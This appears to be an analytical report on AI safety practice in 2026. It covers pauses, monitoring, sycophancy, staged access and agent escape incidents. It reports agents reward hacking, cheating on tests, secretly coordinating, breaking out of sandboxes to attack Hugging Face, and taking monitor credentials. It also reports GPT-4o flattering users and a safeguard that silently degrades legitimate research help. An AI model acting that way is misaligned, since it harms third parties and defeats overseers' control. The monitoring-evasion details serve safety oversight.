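| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet; OpenAI says it contained the incident |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The model had exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests |
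| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| Meta: release of a Muse model | Before mid-September | Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns |

The Astra pause of 7 August is the best example of a company stopping work because of what a model might do. But OpenAI's leaders were dealing with an attack from the month before, and might have been less cautious without it.

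OpenAI could have paused earlier. It later disclosed that in May and June, while it was training research models it never meant to release, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating through a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in one run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got the reward for finishing the task.

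It is understandable that nobody stopped the runs in June. A manager who proposed it would have been asking colleagues to accept a definite delay because of odd behaviour that had hurt no one, in models no customer would ever use. By late July, the manager could have pointed to a victim. Companies that wait for evidence that strong will usually pause too late. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alerts is meant to make people act on weaker evidence.

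The pauses may also have been too short for the problem. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and long-lasting than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). His account is second-hand, but OpenAI's second escape in September fits it.

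### The price of monitoring

Unlike a temporary pause, monitoring uses computing power every day. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). If a model's work takes 100 units of computing power, monitoring takes another 20, so about 17% of the total goes to oversight.

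If OpenAI has a fixed set of processors, monitoring the model leaves less capacity for the model's work. Out of 100 units of capacity, about 83 can go to the work and 17 to monitoring, so a ten-day job would take twelve days.

AFP's report described this more broadly as a need for 20% more computing power, while Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* more precisely applies the figure only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. In August, OpenAI monitored reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. If, for example, half of the company's inference fell into those categories, the total computing power it used for inference would rise by 10%. The increase also varies a lot between tasks.

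The 20% figure happens to match the promise to the Superalignment team, but monitoring's allocation is much more secure. Superalignment needed an executive to take processors away from other teams. Monitoring is a condition of running the model, so its computing budget grows automatically with the work it covers. But it only looks for misbehaviour in the models a company already has. Superalignment was meant to work out how to control much more capable ones, and a company could give monitoring all the computing power it needs while neglecting that research.

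Switching off monitoring will also be tempting, especially if a launch is late, because the same processors could then do 20% more work. Even with monitoring, OpenAI is not guaranteed to catch everything. AFP pointed to OpenAI's own 2025 research, which showed that models aware of the monitoring can learn to keep their real aims out of their written reasoning.

### Should developers slow down together?

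Dario Amodei argued for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. Two companies might each be willing to spend three more months on safety if the other did the same, but each could lose customers by doing it alone, so both launch early. If they can agree on a pace and check that both are keeping to it, both can take the three months. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators inside each developer, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away.

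OpenAI's leaders broadly agree. Altman said in August that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. After Amodei's essay, Altman promised to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace. More than 1,000 people in the technology industry had already signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

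OpenAI is still trying to go faster, however. Over the first weekend of September it published *Research acceleration* (2026), on how AI was speeding up its own research and its aim of building an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at about the same time, Pachocki set out the growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down. A company can want everyone to slow down and still race in the meantime without contradicting itself, so its support for coordination is weak evidence of what it will do without coordination.

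Zuckerberg replied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed to Meta's delay of its own model. He is right that a company can stop alone. OpenAI paused training twice between July and September, and its revenue for that quarter still rose by nearly 50%, according to press reports. But those pauses lasted about two weeks each and were mostly to repair the systems around the models. A company that didn't know how to make its next model follow instructions might need many months, and its rivals could release several models in that time. None of the training pauses of 2026 shows that a company would accept such a long delay alone. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it dropped its pledge to do so in some circumstances.

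Both men have commercial reasons for their positions. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help the leading companies, including Anthropic, stay ahead, while Meta is trying to catch up. That doesn't make either argument wrong, but anyone proposing an agreement would have to persuade the trailing companies that it wasn't a way to keep them behind.

President Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle. He said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably want the government's permission. They would also need its help to reach an agreement that covered Chinese developers such as Moonshot. Embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan that a company can introduce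 without help from rivals or a government, and they do not by themselves delay any model.

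## How do live products and safety research inform each other?

Delaying a release gives testers more time, but some failures appear only when very many people use a model. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 99% chance of missing the problem. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, a failure this rare would occur about 1,200 times a week.

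Live products also reveal uses that the developer didn't plan for. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a failed update to ChatGPT, reports that people had started using the product for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much of even a year earlier.

Developers learn about harmful uses of their products from ratings, complaints, reports of abuse and users' conversations with the model. Safety researchers can respond by changing how the company trains the model or by rewriting the rules on what customers may do. They can also build classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

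### From a complaint to a changed model

Suppose a man complains that ChatGPT praised his decision to stop taking his medication. Support staff have to recognise this as a safety problem and tell the researchers who study the model's behaviour. The researchers look for similar conversations and write a test that measures how often the model responds this way. Engineers then change the training, and whoever approves releases has to be willing to hold back a model that fails the test.

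A user complaint can get lost at several points. Support staff may treat it as a one-off, or researchers may study the problem for months without producing a test that anyone uses. Before April 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but it had not made this work part of its release process. It had tests for deception and hallucination, but mostly used them to track progress rather than to block launches.

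Research findings can also fail to reach the product. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that seeks people's approval, especially through flattery or agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

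The problem began during reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. The new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

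The updated model then generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The main doubts came from expert testers, who talk to each model before launch. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

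The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up ratings as one measure of success, and the company had just trained this model to earn them. Flattery would have raised ratings in both training and the A/B test, so the good result didn't independently confirm that the training had worked. The testers' impressions were vague, but they deserved more weight because they didn't depend on the ratings. The safety tests that could block a launch were little help either, because they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and a sycophantic model can harm people who have asked for nothing improper.

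OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that the model was misbehaving. That night, to reduce the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

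Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model with goals so clearly different from the ones it wanted. OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process.
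- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Letting testers' doubts block a launch is probably the most important of these, because it addresses the decision that OpenAI got wrong. The company had also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but that is a less convincing remedy because someone could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

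### People in distress

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. But it also listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short. A single-question test can't detect this problem, because a model's answers may get worse as a conversation goes on.

In September OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on the work and help evaluate the models.

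The next month, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in tests behind the announcement, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide.

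A reduction of 65–80% leaves 20–35% of the earlier failures, so if ten responses in every hundred had fallen short before, about two to three and a half would do so afterwards. heise online's *ChatGPT* wrongly inferred that more than 20% of all responses were still unsatisfactory. OpenAI also defined the desired behaviour and published its own results, so they are good evidence that it changed the model as it intended, but weaker evidence that fewer people came to harm.

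OpenAI later updated ChatGPT to look for subtle signs of risk that emerge over the course of a conversation. The company, which faces a coordinated group of lawsuits in California over mental health, says in an update that it has also developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. With these tests, OpenAI could check before release for a problem it knows from live use, which it failed to do with emotional reliance in 2025.

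### Teenagers

In January 2026, OpenAI started using a model to predict which ChatGPT users were under 18. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026) explains that the model considers how old the account is, when and how the person uses it, and any age they have given. ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play if the user is a suspected minor or when the user's age is uncertain. OpenAI planned to learn from live use which signals worked best. That is a sensible way to improve the predictions, but in the meantime ChatGPT will restrict some adults and fail to restrict some minors.

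On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, anyone who gives their age as 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, gets this version automatically. It avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Child-safety experts told Bonifacic that OpenAI first had to prove it could be trusted (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

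The best outside evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play. But testers received no parental alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts.

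Alerts might work better on accounts with a longer history, but families that have just set up the feature will often have new accounts. OpenAI would also struggle to learn about missed alerts from complaints, because a parent who receives no alert has no reason to think one was due.

### The same model with different safeguards

Developers can learn from use without giving everyone the same access. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity or biology and is available only to vetted users.

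In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Less than three months later it released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Classifiers passed risky requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

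Anthropic deliberately made those classifiers too strict. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. The change helped most with ordinary medical questions, while professional work in areas such as virology remained blocked.

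In September, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity restrictions too, and said users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. It had commercial reasons to do this. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

A fall in interventions doesn't by itself show that a classifier has become more accurate, since switching it off would have the same effect. Part of the fall in cybersecurity interventions came from a policy change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public model may now look for software vulnerabilities but still may not write the code to exploit them. Anthropic also reported that testing found no critical-severity way around the cyber safeguards. This result matters more for safety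 than the 60% figure, but it is harder for customers to judge.

Staged access is most useful for learning what mistakes safeguards make and how a model can help defenders. It is less useful for predicting misuse, because attackers are unlikely to pass the vetting. A year without incidents among approved users would therefore be weak evidence that giving everyone the same access would be safe.

The feedback also depends on users knowing when a safeguard has taken effect. In June, Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 to make it less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Willison (2026) drew attention to this part of the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Unlike the biology safeguards, these restrictions were invisible to the user and did not switch to another model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* raised concerns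 about the effect on users who help people to understand AI and spread its use. Someone doing legitimate research could mistake the restriction for ordinary poor performance and never complain, so Anthropic would have little chance of correcting the error.

### Whom does staged access favour?

OpenAI also varies its cyber safeguards by user. In April 2026, it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026). In August, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reported that many defenders still found that AI models refused too many legitimate requests. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained to refuse less, and two approval levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

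OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after warning about Astra's hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers how capable a model is, not who gets to use it. The people who run the access programme therefore largely decide who the users are.

The table shows the position at the end of November, based on a help page from OpenAI.

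| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
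| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. An independent researcher who finds software flaws for a living therefore can't normally get fewer refusals from Astra, while a large company's security team can. There are good reasons to favour companies, which are easier to identify and have more to lose by breaking the rules. But independent researchers also find serious flaws, and attackers won't target only approved companies' software.

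Anthropic, too, initially limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, although it was working with the US government to admit others at home and abroad. It also used the model in its own product for finding vulnerabilities in customers' code. Anthropic therefore decides who can buy the unrestricted model and sells other customers a service based on it.

### Can AI models do the safety research?

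Once researchers have built a test for a problem, an AI model may be able to do much of the work of fixing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic.

For each failure, five Claude agents worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours.

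The score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined results from several tests using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

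Claude found methods that improved all ten behaviours, including on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, and Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Claude's search took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

Anthropic warned against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude's figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For deception, the size of Claude's lead depends heavily on which results are compared. Claude closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six humans' proposals averaged 20%, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The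 experiment is still impressive as a cheap way to generate ideas, since each agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This setup is closer to how a developer might use automated researchers, but it repeats part of the problem with GPT-4o. Sonnet 5 was optimising results on Petri, a tool that simulates conversations to provoke misbehaviour, and Petri also supplied the final score. The researchers rejected methods that made the model better at recognising tests, which removes one way of getting a misleadingly good result.

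A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance, but a few tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. Anthropic thinks it caught most cases because Claude tended to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but cautions that future models might not.

An earlier version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title adds "well-characterized", which is an important qualification. Claude can try 150 ways to reduce sycophancy because researchers have already named it and built tests for it. If automated research works as well on large models, a larger share of the human work will be noticing new failures in live products.

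### Privacy, secrecy and slow harms

Looking for those failures can mean reading what customers wrote. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it required all traffic on models of that class to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Businesses with confidential data had reason to object, and by September Anthropic was developing a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff will do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without data retention. These changes are much better for privacy, but Anthropic will see less of what its models do, and an attacker who works for the customer may be reviewed by a colleague.

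Only the developer can see how its whole user base uses its product. The Youth AI Safety Institute could send thousands of prompts to ChatGPT, but it could not count how often real teenagers encounter the failures it found. OpenAI can estimate this, and it decides which figures to publish. Its claims about users in distress would be more convincing if independent researchers could draw their own sample of conversations, with identifying details removed.

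Harm that builds up slowly is difficult to find even with complete data. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious within days because so many people encountered it at once. If a chatbot gradually made some users lonelier, no single conversation would necessarily look wrong, and the users might rate every answer highly. To detect this, a developer would have to follow willing users for many months and compare them with similar people who used the product less or not at all. The model would probably have changed by then. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

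## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about internal safety management?

OpenAI kept detailed records of what its agents did in July 2026, but it did not realise that they had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. By then Hugging Face had found the break-in, reported it to the police and told the public. Any developer that tests powerful agents should expect some of them to leave their test environment eventually. It needs staff who will notice quickly and a way for them to alert someone who can stop the work.

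Most of the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI, which published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published a report the same day, but its terms covered the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's agents started the message board in May on one of the company's internal services. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access around that time, more than six weeks before the attack. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say what the team did with this information.

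On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. They may have thought it was working as intended, since its purpose was to make agents hack software.

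A week later the agents' activity crashed the internal service. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp what it meant. Yet their own responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

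OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The company had treated the episode as a security fault, so it repaired the service and kept using the same models. But it had trained some of those models while the message board and internet access were available. They may well have learned to look for both, and repairing the service would not change that. An alignment researcher would have been more likely than a security engineer to raise this problem before the restart. OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart.

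An OpenAI employee also told TIME anonymously that models had broken out of their test environments before and "we always try to patch them", as quoted in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Patching is necessary, but a team that patches often can come to treat escapes as routine and stop asking why the model keeps trying to escape.

The 27 June alert is the clearest case of someone deciding to let the work continue. It is missing from the 16-entry timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the shorter post that most people are likely to read. To its credit, OpenAI includes the alert in the full report and admits in both documents that it could have responded earlier.

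### From the attack to its discovery

The new round of tests involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

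Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell after many of their runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended then. The attack may have stopped because the tests were over.

The hack was also fast. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. If a responder had seen a warning in the evening and left it for the morning meeting, most of the damage could have happened overnight.

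Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement. It blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems. Agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. Axios reported that these included credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI's responders also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI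 server. The same day, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI was lucky to learn of the attack on Hugging Face when it did. The agents' separate activity on OpenAI's own systems set off the alert. Without that activity, the company might have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face followed up the server name. OpenAI had no monitoring that reliably detected when its agents were harming others.

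Once OpenAI had made the connection, it moved quickly. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models that had led the attack. But on 29 July they shut down another version that they had missed. OpenAI's list of where these models were running was evidently incomplete, and a company needs a complete list to be sure it has stopped a model everywhere.

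### Who was in charge of the test?

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. But a monitor that only alerts staff need not affect the score. OpenAI did not monitor these tests, although it already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents.

According to The Decoder, sources told Reuters that OpenAI evaluated models on a separate system that was not monitored by default. They also said that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI therefore had less oversight of agents it had told to hack than of agents helping its programmers.

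The test was also flawed. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those 198 were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get a passing score.

The people who managed ExploitGym could have noticed the unsolved tasks, and the security staff knew about the flaws in the internal service. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but together they meant that OpenAI was giving very persistent agents a reason to cheat and a possible way out. This is a good argument for giving each test environment one owner who is responsible for its tasks, network and monitoring, and who must approve any restart after an incident.

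OpenAI's plans partly address this. The company has promised to specify which teams must respond when a model misbehaves, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and restart. These rules are sensible, but it's striking that a company testing models for dangerous hacking abilities still had to clarify them in August.

### The other incidents

Other companies' agents also escaped, as OpenAI's spokesman pointed out in response to a lawsuit in which California alleges 80 known incidents (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The table compares the main cases from the summer, including tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers, and by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

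| Event | When agents acted | Who discovered it, and when | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the break-in by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | OpenAI knew in August | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September |
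| Anthropic's models in three organisations | During tests dating back to April | Anthropic knew by 30 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, with related cases at Meta and Google | By 29 July | Irregular, by 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; OpenAI told the public on 4 August |
| AISI's tests of models from OpenAI and another developer | From 25 July | AISI, on 28 July | AISI told OpenAI on 3 August; OpenAI told the public on 4 August |

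Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the company had misconfigured evaluations involving Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Some of the breaches may have gone unnoticed for about three months. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure had the useful effect of prompting other developers to review their records, and that they had not been looking carefully before.

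### What went wrong at the outside testers

Irregular told the models in its tests that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them, so they did not have to bypass any security to get online. The name of a fictional target in the test also happened to match a real website. A model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026).

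Somebody could have prevented this by trying to open an ordinary web page from inside the test environment before starting, and by checking whether the invented name was already in use. Several developers relied on the same contractor, so its mistakes affected more than one of them. OpenAI's post mentions related incidents at other developers without naming them.

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack and named some systems that were off limits, but it did not say how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went too far. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two, and the other developer's models in the rest. In one of its two, Sol signed up for outside services that it did not need for the task.

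AISI did better than OpenAI at detecting the problem and stopping it. It noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because AISI was dealing with 19 events rather than hundreds of cooperating agents. After containing the activity, AISI waited six days to tell OpenAI, which could have been testing the same model elsewhere in that time without knowing about the new behaviour.

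When a developer gives a contractor a powerful model with its safeguards lowered, both need to know in advance who checks the isolation and who can stop the test. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on these responsibilities with outside testers, how credentials are handled and how incidents are reported. It should probably also ask for proof of isolation before each risky test, since Irregular presumably believed its environment was isolated.

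### How soon should a developer tell the victim?

OpenAI notified Hugging Face quickly once it knew there was something to report, but it was much slower in the Medicare case. It learned of the access in August and told Australia on 10 September, between ten days and nearly six weeks later. By then, more than ten weeks had passed since the agents got in.

A developer may want to investigate before telling another organisation that a model has accessed its systems. The developer might not know which model was responsible or what information it accessed, and a false alarm would waste the organisation's time. But until the organisation hears about the access, it won't know to change its passwords or look for other damage. It may also routinely delete old logs, which would make the investigation harder for everyone.

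The Hugging Face case is a good argument for contacting the other company early. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had found some credentials but had not yet established that its agents were behind the attack. The two companies established this by comparing their evidence. If OpenAI had waited for certainty before making contact, it would have lacked the evidence it needed to confirm its agents' role.

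California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The Medicare case may not count as one, but the limit is a reasonable comparison. If OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August, it took longer than 15 days to report it. Developers could set themselves a much shorter deadline, perhaps a day or two, for telling the owner of an affected system, and send the details later.

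### Does OpenAI's new monitoring work?

OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its employees' use of its coding tool, Codex. Business Today describes a system with several layers. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models review its reasoning and use of tools. AI agents can then read the full record of a run and decide whether a person needs to look at it.

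OpenAI replayed the July records through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. If the replay is a fair guide, staff would have had more than 30 hours to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face. The alert that actually led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began.

There is reason to be cautious about this result because it comes from OpenAI itself, which already knew what the agents had done. When its researchers reviewed the incident in August, they improved their monitor specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. The improved monitor should therefore do well on the July records, but it might do worse on an escape that looks different.

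It is also unclear when the agents "escaped". An alert about 30 hours before the break-in would have come on 9 or 10 July, but agents reached the internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's own timeline. The replay probably measured from a later, more serious step. An alert then would still have left time to act, but "30 minutes after the escape" may overstate the system's speed.

The bigger limitation is that a replay can't test what people would have done with the alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alert reached the on-call staff, who investigated, found the right test and let it run. Faster alerts would not have helped much if staff had made the same decision. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing serious alerts may therefore matter more than the monitors. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

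The September escape that led to OpenAI's second training pause is better evidence, because it tested the monitoring during a live run. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Eighteen minutes is quick enough to interrupt an attack that takes 13 hours. But this is a single case, again reported by the company, and it doesn't show how many escapes the monitoring misses.

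OpenAI could get a better estimate by running unannounced drills. Internal auditors or an outside team could stage new kinds of escape in a safe copy of the research environment and record how long the people on call take to stop the run. Some drills should happen at three in the morning, and some should look like a test that is going well.

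## What are outside evaluators allowed to see and publish?

Outside teams need the developer's permission to run drills like these, and can publish the results only if their contract allows it. Evaluators won better terms during 2026. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish a post about testing a single model. By mid-October, six METR employees had access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic had no veto over their findings. Sam Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November are much narrower.

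### Testing a model, reviewing evidence and auditing conduct

Testing a model requires the least access. The developer connects the evaluator to the model, and the evaluator gives it tasks and scores the results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, using both the finished model and a version without its usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's unedited written reasoning, which may reveal that a model is cheating or has recognised that it is being tested. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post because it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and received sensitive information.

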